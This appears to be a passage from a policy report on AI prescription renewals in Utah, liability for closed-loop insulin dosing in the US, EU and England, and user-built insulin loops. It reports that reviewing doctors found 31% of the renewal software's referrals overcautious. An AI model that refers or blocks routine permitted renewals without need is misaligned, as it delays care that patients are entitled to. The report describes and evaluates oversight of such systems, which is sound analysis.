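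The comparison is weaker for a device like the iLet, because the prescriber is responsible for choosing the device and the patient but can't change the doses. If a patient's doses look too high, the clinician can do little except raise the glucose target or take the patient off the device. Prescribers therefore have reason to read the labelling more carefully than they would for a pump they can program.

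An insulin controller may change the dose every five minutes, but it never decides whether the patient should be taking insulin. Utah's prescription-renewal software does make that kind of decision, authorising a patient to stay on a drug for up to another 90 days, but it can't change the dose.

### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular state rules for supervised trials. The office signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* described Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

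In the signed text of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software renews a prescription under the agreement. The division makes a similar promise to doctors whose names appear on renewals but who don't deal with the patient. All federal law still applies, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

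A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it authorises 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

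Doctors withdraw in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the pilot seven months after its launch, when it was still in phase one and a doctor was approving every renewal. According to the article, Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase. The office can amend the plan in writing, but anyone using the pilot as a model would need to find out which version applies. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the pilot could continue beyond that only with an extension, available once on request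 for up to a year.

The phases are a sensible way to reduce supervision gradually, but the numbers are small. If all 250 patients in phase one came through without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The sampling in phase three is weaker still. Suppose 10,000 renewals in one month include ten dangerous ones. The chance that a 5% sample misses all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With a 10% sample it is still about 35%. Random sampling works for estimating how often common errors occur, but Utah will need complaints, pharmacists and hospital records to find rare ones.

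### Which drugs, and whose insurance

The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list of about 190 permitted drugs leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Insulin is therefore excluded. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with regular blood tests, and it originally included flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients.

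In that memorandum, dated 6 May, the office proposed removing flecainide. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners such as apixaban answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. These are good changes, but the need for them suggests that the original list was less cautious than the state had said.

Doctronic said at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. The pilot agreement requires the company to have adequate "financial resources" and to protect the state from claims, but it doesn't require insurance. Doctronic's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Insurance is of limited use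 to an injured patient if the company's terms exclude liability, so a state running a similar trial should settle both insurance and liability before the first prescription.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

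A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second accepted it | 4 |
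| Recommended renewal | Neither accepted it | 2 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor agreed this was right | 19 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is more useful because the second doctor saw only the disagreements, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If another doctor had also rechecked the 66 renewals that the first one accepted, some might have failed. But doctors also disagree with each other about renewals, and the results don't show how often two doctors would differ on the same cases without software, so 91% agreement could be as good as ordinary care or noticeably worse.

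The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could spot a bad conclusion but would often have missed a question the software should have asked. The state has since started an independent review, which partly answers a criticism in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which noted in March that nobody planned to evaluate the system independently.

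There is less evidence on actual harm and benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its software and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

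### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to consider whether the dose, side effects or other drugs have changed. They added that patients who skip this step can stay on outdated treatment for years.

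The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also noted that the board's role is advisory and suggested that the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

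The state had a good answer to the request for an immediate halt. As long as doctors check every renewal in advance, patients in the pilot may well get more attention than those whose own clinic approves refills in a batch at the end of the day. The office adds in its memorandum that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. It also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

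But the board's argument is mainly about phases two and three, where it is stronger. The office concedes in the same memorandum that long-term illness, the pilot's whole subject, is where a patient's full history matters most and where a short online interview is least likely to capture it. It still chose to encourage rather than require patients to share their health records, because a requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor. That is reasonable for a trial, provided the state compares the patients who share records with those who don't before it lets the doctors stop checking. The state should also have consulted the board before the launch, when objections to particular drugs such as flecainide would have been easiest to address.

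Utah has since gone further by allowing software to issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's software may do so until October 2027 for acne treatments applied to the skin. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily, and then check a weekly sample.

Neither agreement settles what federal law allows. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, says that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the acne software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. That is unlikely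 to help manufacturers of dosing systems, because software that commands an insulin pump is clearly a medical device. Even if a state let the software prescribe the insulin, the company would still need the FDA's clearance or approval to sell it.

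## Assigning liability when a dose causes harm

Permission to sell a dosing system doesn't settle who pays if a dose injures someone. Liability is especially hard to assign for an insulin loop, because different companies may have made the parts, a clinic may have chosen the settings, and the patient may have been responsible for answering the alarms. A hypothetical incident shows what an injured patient would have to prove against each company and the clinic.

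### An overdose with several possible causes

A woman with type 1 diabetes uses a sensor from company A, a controller from company B and a pump from company C. While she sleeps, her glucose is steady at about 120 mg/dL, but between 1:00 and 1:40 a.m. the sensor's readings climb to 270. Her clinic has entered a setting that assumes one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, although her recent records show a fall of about 60. The controller calculates that she needs 4 units, but its cap on active correction insulin limits the dose to 2, which the pump delivers. At 2:20 her phone sounds an alert asking for a finger-prick test, but she sleeps through it. At 3:40 she has a seizure, falls out of bed and suffers a permanent head injury.

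| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | Sensor | 270 mg/dL |
| 1:40 | Controller | 4 units needed, limited to 2 |
| 1:40 | Pump | 2 units delivered since 1:00 |
| 2:20 | Phone | Alert sent, not acknowledged |
| 3:50 | Ambulance | Finger-prick 38 mg/dL, sensor still showing 250 |

None of the devices recorded her true glucose, so the ambulance crew's test is the first proof that the sensor was wrong. The pump's record makes it unlikely that she really was at 270 at 1:40 and that the sensor failed later, as Company A could argue. Two units lower her glucose by about 120, which would have taken her from 270 to 150, not to 38. If she started at 120, the same dose easily explains a reading of 38. To defend its account, Company A would have to suggest something the log doesn't show, such as an extra injection with a pen.

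| Party | What has to be proved | What the records suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A (sensor) | The sensor was defective, or A was careless, and the false reading led to the dose | Strong evidence of a false reading, but not of its cause |
| B (controller) | A safer design or a better warning would have prevented the injury | A cap of 1 unit would have left her at about 60 |
| C (pump) | The pump delivered the wrong amount, or should have refused the command | It delivered what B's controller commanded |
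| Clinic | The setting was careless, and the right one would have prevented the injury | The right setting would have led to the same dose |
| User | The companies must prove that she was careless | She didn't acknowledge the alert, but she was asleep |

The clinic made a clear mistake, but it probably didn't cause the injury. With the correct setting, the controller would have calculated

(270 − 110) / 60 = 2.7 units

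and the cap would still have stopped it at 2, perhaps a few minutes later. Without a log that recorded both the calculated dose and the cap, a court might well have blamed the clinic.

### Who has the logs?

Novacheck, Burnett and Brinson (2019), in *Interoperability in Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, advise makers of insulin systems to prepare for lawsuits by having each device record all communications, user inputs and device states. In an accident involving several devices, these records may be the only objective evidence. They expect accurate logs to help defendants more often than patients, since a log can contradict an injured person's account. But they concede that if a device did malfunction, its log may prove the patient's case.

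Logs can also be misleading about the user. Novacheck and colleagues suggest that a history of following instructions could defeat a claim that the warnings confused the user. In the invented case, company B might show that the woman had answered 40 earlier alerts. Her answers would prove that she understood the alerts, but not that she could hear one at 2:20 a.m. The log should therefore record each alert's volume and duration, and whether the phone was in silent mode.

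The records may be spread over the patient's phone and the servers of three companies, each of which deletes data on its own schedule. In US courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence it controls, and the judge can punish it if it doesn't. Novacheck and colleagues cite a 2014 drug case in which the judge told jurors that they could draw negative conclusions from missing documents. The jury awarded $6 billion in punitive damages, which the court later cut to $36.8 million.

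The patient has to preserve evidence too, because someone may throw away the disposable sensor or send it back to the manufacturer before anyone independent has examined it. After a serious overdose, the patient or family should keep the sensor, tubing and pump, avoid resetting the phone, and ask all three companies in writing to preserve their data.

### Defects and negligence in the United States

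American product liability law varies by state, but most courts recognise three kinds of defect. One is a design defect, which affects every device made to that design. In many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If the woman sued company B, she could propose a cap of 1 unit or a check that stops further insulin when readings don't respond. Company B would answer that a 1-unit cap would keep glucose too high for hours in people whose glucose really is 270. The jury would then have to weigh the risk of too much insulin against the risk of too little, much as the designers did.

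A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one sensor with a faulty coating. To prove one, an injured patient would need to examine the sensor or find similar failures in its batch. A single wrong reading isn't proof, because even a good sensor is sometimes wrong. If every sensor of that model drifts when someone sleeps on it, the defect is in the design.

Failure-to-warn claims are the most common, according to Novacheck and colleagues, partly because the expert evidence they need costs less. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription device generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. Some courts have refused to apply it to devices that patients operate at home. A California appeals court did so in 2016 for a cold-therapy machine, and an insulin loop seems similar. An injured patient would also have to show that a better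 warning would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if she was asleep at the time.

To prove negligence, the patient would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. She would probably claim both negligence and a design defect against company B, because American courts disagree on whether software by itself is a "product". Negligence is also the usual claim against a clinic. Expert witnesses would describe how a competent clinician chooses the insulin setting, and the patient would have to prove that an error in the setting caused her injury.

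Suppose a jury values the injury at $2 million and puts 50% of the fault on A, 30% on B and 20% on the woman for missing the alert. She should receive $1.6 million. Many states have wholly or partly abolished the rule that a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one defendant. In those states, she might collect only B's share, $600,000, if A is bankrupt. In states that keep the rule, B would have to pay the full $1.6 million and try to recover $1 million from A.

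### Lohr, Riegel and preemption

A federal statute blocks state requirements for a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This rule, called preemption, covers jury verdicts as well as state statutes, because a verdict that a design was unsafe effectively requires the company to change the design.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a pacemaker wire that had failed. The FDA had cleared the device as equivalent to an older one. The US Supreme Court let her claims proceed because clearance had tested equivalence, not safety, and hadn't required any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. That device had premarket approval, so the FDA had reviewed its safety in detail and the company couldn't make changes affecting safety without permission. The Court held that federal law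 preempted his claims about design, manufacture and labelling.

Premarket approval doesn't protect a manufacturer that violates its terms. If a company uses a weaker plastic than the one the FDA approved and the part breaks, the injured person can bring a "parallel" claim, because state law then requires only what federal law already required.

The majority in *Riegel* argued that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients the same design helped, while the FDA has to consider both. That argument makes sense for a dosing cap, which involves this trade-off. But the FDA decides before the device is in wide use, when rare overdoses may not have appeared yet. If the evidence later changes, preemption can leave an injured person without compensation for a risk that nobody weighed.

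### What happened in real cases

*Walker v. Medtronic* (2012) shows how hard it can be to win a parallel claim. A man with an implanted pain pump died of an overdose, and his widow said the pump had delivered too much of the drug. The pump's approval application stated that it would deliver within 15% of the programmed rate, and she argued that exceeding that margin violated a federal requirement. A federal appeals court ruled for Medtronic by two votes to one. The widow had accepted that the company designed and made the pump as approved, and the majority held that the 15% figure wasn't a binding performance standard.

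Company A could use the same reasoning. The FDA's rule for integrated glucose sensors requires the manufacturer's study to contain no sensor reading above 180 mg/dL when true glucose is below 70. Her sensor showed 250 when her glucose was 38. But the requirement applies to study results rather than to every sensor sold, so her reading wouldn't prove a violation by itself.

*Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013) concerned a man who was paralysed after tissue grew around the catheter of his pain pump. A federal appeals court let him argue that Medtronic should have reported earlier problems to the FDA, which might then have warned doctors. In 2018 Arizona's Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, another pain-pump case, because Arizona law imposes no duty to report to the FDA. Whether a failure to report supports a claim can therefore depend on the state.

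The closest real case to the hypothetical one is *Kubicki v. Medtronic* (2018), in which a student who used an insulin pump suffered brain damage after a long period of low blood glucose. The pump had premarket approval, but its tubing set had reached the market by clearance. The court assessed preemption separately for each part and let some of the family's claims continue. A federal appeals court took the same approach that year in a case about a hip implant. The sensor, controller and pump in an insulin loop could therefore have different legal protection even though they gave the overdose together.

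Courts sometimes hold manufacturers liable. In 2009 a Washington appeals court upheld an award of about $40 million against Edwards Lifesciences, whose heart monitor had overheated a catheter during surgery and burned a patient's heart. The company already knew about the software fault that caused the overheating.

### Does the easier route bring more lawsuits?

The FDA moved insulin controllers from premarket approval to clearance, which takes away most of the protection from lawsuits that *Riegel* gave their makers. The special controls may restore some of it, but Novacheck and colleagues wrote in 2019 that courts hadn't yet decided whether the controls for insulin systems would block claims.

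Rulings on other devices suggest that special controls block only claims that touch something they specifically require. In 1997 a federal appeals court found a warning claim about tampons preempted, because FDA rules dictated what the label had to say about toxic shock syndrome. In 2020 the same court allowed claims about a cleared blood-vessel filter because no FDA requirement specific to the device conflicted with them. On that reasoning, the likely results for company B's controller are:

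| Claim against B | With premarket approval | With clearance and special controls |
|---|---|---|
| The cap should have been 1 unit | Blocked | Probably allowed, since no rule sets a cap |
| The label should have warned about sensor drift | Blocked | Uncertain, since rules dictate part of the label |
| The software on her phone differed from the authorised version | Allowed | Allowed |
| B should have told the FDA about earlier overdoses | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

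The move therefore probably exposes the manufacturer to more claims, especially about design. This seems a fair trade, because a company that gets to market faster, under rules that leave the dose cap to its own judgement, should be ready to defend that judgement in court. If the FDA later added a numerical cap to the special controls, patients would be safer and manufacturers that complied would have a much stronger preemption defence.

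### Europe's new product liability law

Since the 1980s, manufacturers in the EU have been liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A closed-loop system bought in October 2026 stays under the old rules. But if a company later sends out an update that substantially modifies the controller, the modified product counts as newly supplied on the date of the update, so the new rules could apply to it.

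European Union law now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone, in a pump or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the effect of connected products and any ability to keep learning after sale. Safety expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical devices. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. Company B would therefore struggle to defend a dangerous dose by pointing to an alert that a sleeping person missed.

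The woman may also be able to sue B for A's faulty sensor. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it has authorised others to connect to its product. Merely making a connection possible, or recommending a brand, doesn't count as authorisation. If B tested its controller with A's sensor and formally approved the combination, it has probably authorised the connection. She could then claim the whole amount from B, A or both, and leave them to divide the cost. No contract can exclude or cap this liability, so a term like Doctronic's $200 limit wouldn't restrict an injury claim under the Directive.

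A company that can still send updates after the sale remains liable for defects an update introduces and for harm caused by not supplying a needed security update. It isn't liable if the user failed to install an update it had supplied. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was negligent, but not because a hacker exploited a weakness in the product.

### Easier proof under the Directive

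The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that such duties are already familiar to companies in England and Ireland but have been very limited in many other European countries. The company can also ask her for evidence, which could include the data on her phone.

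The court must presume a defect if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence that the court ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use

If a defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The European Union gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

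A sensor that shows 250 when the wearer is at 38 might be an obvious malfunction. If company B's controller were a neural network, the woman could also argue that she can't reasonably be expected to prove the reason for each dose. The presumptions help her less against company C, whose log shows that the pump delivered the doses as instructed.

A missing log can also lead to a presumption, but only if the law required the product to keep a log. The IEC standard isn't law, and EU device law doesn't specify what a dosing controller must record. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but that duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. For now, a European patient harmed by a controller with a poor log may have to rely on other presumptions.

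### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

The Directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025), a tracker last updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws and eight other countries as having published bills. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December, five days before the deadline, its government had not put a bill before parliament.

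In a country that missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, a patient generally can't use it directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for failing to act, but neither is as useful as a national law passed on time.

Some differences between national laws will remain after every country has acted. Most of the bills that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, though not Finland's, let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The difference could matter when a learned controller fails in a way no published test would have revealed.

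The new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the claim against the clinic, which depends on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have given people bringing fault-based claims access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs these claims. A study that Andrea Bertolini wrote for the European Parliament later that year recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to the victim. The Product Liability Directive does apply to a hospital that builds its own controller, because it treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

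### English law

England still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows Europe's older rules. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products but lacks the presumptions in the newer European rules, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers software on its own. The Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025.

A claim against the clinic would be for negligence. Under the *Bolam* test, clinicians aren't negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have acted the same way, though a court can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. The woman would also have to prove that the wrong setting caused the injury, and the pump's cap makes that very hard.

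In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave a falsely low oxygen reading. Staff gave extra oxygen, and the baby later lost most of his sight. The Court of Appeal held that the senior doctor who missed the mistake was negligent, but that the junior had done enough by asking him to check. The House of Lords ordered a new trial on causation because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the blindness. Staff who get a false reading may therefore avoid blame by asking for help, while the patient may still fail to prove what caused the harm.

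### Do clinicians become liability sinks?

Burton and colleagues describe a "liability gap", in which people harmed by an autonomous system bear the losses themselves because the system's complexity makes it hard to hold anyone liable. Liability is separate from moral blame, since an insurer can pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", which would narrow the gap and keep the law from distorting decisions about whether to use a machine.

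In a 2024 paper led by the intensive-care doctor Tom Lawton, several of the same researchers argued that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", absorbing legal blame as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. The developer makes most of the decision, but the clinician is the last person involved, has a clear duty to the patient and is much easier to sue than a software company.

In the United States, if a controller has premarket approval, preemption may prevent the family from suing over its design and leave the clinic as the only defendant. Jurors may also be harsh on someone who overlooked a machine's warning. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI program had found, compared with 56% when the radiologist had used no AI. An anaesthetist who dismissed ten false alarms and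 then missed a real one could face the same reaction.

One argument for keeping some liability with clinicians is that they still have duties they can perform. They choose the patient, check the settings, teach the user and respond when something goes wrong. An anaesthetist who leaves the room while a machine is giving propofol should answer for that, whatever the software did. Removing all liability from clinicians would also give hospitals less reason to pay for training and staff.

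Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different decisions. Lawton and colleagues wrote mainly about software that recommends a treatment for a clinician to approve. With a dosing system, nobody approves each dose, so it would make little sense to treat the clinician as having chosen it. The risk of unfair blame is greatest for staff who supervise the system. For example, if an alarm sounds too late for a nurse to prevent an injury, the nurse didn't cause the injury by failing to stop the dose.

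In English NHS hospitals, the employer normally pays the damages, so the clinician is more likely to bear the blame than the cost. A complaint to the professional regulator can still threaten the clinician's career. Hospitals should refuse purchase contracts that make the clinician responsible for "all dosing decisions", because such a term puts liability on the person with the least control over the algorithm.

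### Who should pay first?

Strict liability gives manufacturers a good reason to improve their designs. It removes the need to prove carelessness, but the parties can still dispute whether the system was defective and whether it caused the harm. Such disputes can take years. Studdert and colleagues (2006) found that 1,452 closed American malpractice claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar that patients received, lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents.

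Companies can also divide liability by contract. This works well when one manufacturer chooses its partners, since the sensor maker can agree to reimburse its partners for sensor faults. Novacheck and colleagues point out that companies in truly open systems may have no such agreement, because a part can connect to any other part that meets the criteria. The FDA's special controls require controller companies to agree with their partners on complaints and injury reports, but not on who pays. A contract doesn't speed up payment to the patient unless it names one company to pay first.

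Insurance protects patients if a company fails. The French manufacturer PIP sold breast implants filled with unauthorised silicone and went into liquidation in 2010. Its insurance policy covered only women treated in France. EU law now requires device makers to have financial cover in proportion to the risk, the type of device and the size of the company. An insurer can dispute a claim just as a manufacturer can, so insurance alone doesn't make payment faster. Patients would be paid sooner if the law made the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the responsible companies afterwards.

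New Zealand's public no-fault accident scheme covers treatment injuries, including those caused by equipment failure, and must decide even complicated claims within nine months. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensatory damages. Under such a scheme, the injured woman wouldn't have to prove which company was responsible. But manufacturers have less reason to prevent injuries unless the scheme charges them according to their record or regulators act on the scheme's data.

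| Approach | Speed for the patient | Incentive to prevent harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict manufacturer liability | Often years | Strong for manufacturers, weak for clinics | High legal costs per claim |
| Contracts between companies | No faster, unless one company pays first | Good if the cost falls on whoever controls the fault | Low once signed |
| Compulsory insurance | Months if the insurer must pay first | Good if premiums follow each product's record | Adds to the price of the device |
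| No-fault scheme | Months | Weak without charges based on injuries | Low per claim, but more claims |

Administrators of a no-fault scheme for closed-loop insulin systems would have trouble deciding which injuries to cover. People with diabetes can have severe hypoglycaemia whether or not they use a closed loop. If 100,000 users had 15 severe episodes per 100 patient-years, a rate between the two in the iLet trial, there would be 15,000 episodes a year. The closed loop would have caused some of them, failed to prevent others and been unrelated to the rest. The scheme could limit payment to lasting injuries after a logged fault, but this would exclude overdoses in which every part worked as designed.

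When a loop combines parts from several companies, the best arrangement is probably strict liability, with one insured company required to pay the patient first. The controller's maker is the natural choice because it decides which sensors and pumps its software will accept. In the invented incident, B's insurer would pay the woman within months, then use the sensor's records to recover most of the money from A.

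## Handling systems that patients build or alter themselves

Requiring the controller's manufacturer to pay first works only when a company makes the controller. Thousands of people with type 1 diabetes use insulin loops that no company sells. They link an ordinary glucose sensor and pump with free software, and no regulator has approved the combination. Software already sets these patients' doses, so clinicians and pharmacists have to decide how to care for them.

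### How people came to build their own loops

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* dates the movement from 2013, when people with type 1 diabetes and their families began working together online under the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting. At the time, companies sold sensors and pumps, but no system that both raised and lowered insulin automatically. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm to do this. They published the code in 2015, according to MDedge's *‘DIY’ artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022). Their project is called OpenAPS, and the AndroidAPS app now runs its algorithm on phones. Other volunteers developed Loop, an iPhone app, also in 2015.

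Loop first worked because some older Medtronic pumps had a security weakness that let them accept unsecured remote commands, so a phone could control them through a small radio bridge (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*). Developers added support for the Omnipod pump in 2019.

To build a system, the user obtains a compatible sensor and pump, turns the published code into an app and installs it on their phone. Volunteers publish code rather than a finished app because a finished app would need a regulator's approval. The user then enters a background insulin rate, a glucose target, the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers and how far one unit lowers glucose. The app uses these settings in every calculation, so a wrong one affects dose after dose, and the user can run the system without a clinic having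 checked them.

Many people started building their own loops because they could not get or afford a commercial one. Roberts, Moore and Quigley (2021), in *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?*, put the price of a commercial system in Britain at about £2,600 to £3,700, plus at least £1,500 a year for supplies. That reason weakened in England in December 2023, when the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended hybrid loops for many people with type 1 diabetes. It is still strong in China, where no commercial loop had approval, according to the January 2026 case report *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control*.

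Other patients want settings that commercial products don't offer, or want to stop announcing meals. Until CamAPS Liberty went on sale, open-source systems were the only way to stop announcing meals outside a trial. Nobody has to register a user-built system, but *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* (Cleal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 10,000 users.

### How well do these systems work?

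The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 44 people to AndroidAPS and 53 to an ordinary pump with a sensor. Half the participants were children aged 7 to 15. At 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range was 71.2% with AndroidAPS and 54.5% without it, an adjusted gain of 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, but the AndroidAPS group was followed for only about 20 patient-years, so the trial could rule out only rates of either event above roughly 15 per 100 patient-years.

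CREATE tested the algorithm more than the practice of building a system. The researchers chose the pump and used a modified version of the software. The Hospitalist notes that they also set the glucose targets, which users normally choose themselves.

Lum and colleagues studied people who set up Loop without guidance from the researchers. Among 558 new users, average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. They had 18.7 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years, close to the rate in the iLet group. They had reported a rate of 181 for the three months before they started.

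The true fall was probably much smaller than tenfold. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, while the researchers reviewed the later ones and counted only those that met a strict definition. Some people may also have started Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. The timing of the later episodes is more useful to a clinic. The rate was 27.3 in the first three months, which implies a rate of about 10 in the next three. Unless the people having trouble stopped reporting, new users need the most support at the start.

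The study also had no control group, and its participants were not typical patients. Their average glycated haemoglobin was already 6.8%, and 70% of those who gave their income had at least $100,000 a year. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all for supplying too little data. Surveys of current users have a similar problem because they miss anyone who gave up or never got the software working. In one such survey, *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life*, Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026) found an average time in range of 78.5% among 62 Brazilians on AndroidAPS.

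*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, September 2026) compared 143 young Canadians on open-source systems with 55 on a commercial loop. One person in each group had severe hypoglycaemia, and average glucose control was similar. Hejla and colleagues call the open-source systems "non-inferior", which is too strong, because their 18-month results for glycated haemoglobin cover only 14 of the 143 open-source users and they don't say how much worse a result would have to be to count as inferior. A Vancouver clinic built and supported the systems, so these patients had far more help than most users get.

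*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results on unannounced meals from CLOSE-IT, a randomised trial of AndroidAPS in adults. Time in range was 66% for people who stopped announcing meals and 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of an hour and a half a day.

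### Talking about a system, and treating someone who uses one

The evidence is good enough that a clinician shouldn't treat someone with a user-built loop as reckless. It gives much weaker support for suggesting that someone who struggles with their current pump build one. Some clinicians are more cautious, and in a survey that Roberts and colleagues cite, 41 of 317 said they would refuse to supply devices intended for such a loop.

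Roberts and colleagues argue that British doctors who avoid discussing user-built loops have misread the definition of "prescribing" used by their regulator, the General Medical Council. The definition is broad enough to include advice, so doctors worry that mentioning a loop counts as prescribing it. Roberts and colleagues answer that prescribing means directing a patient towards some action. A doctor who says that these systems exist, that the evidence is limited and that this patient would probably find one hard to manage has only given information.

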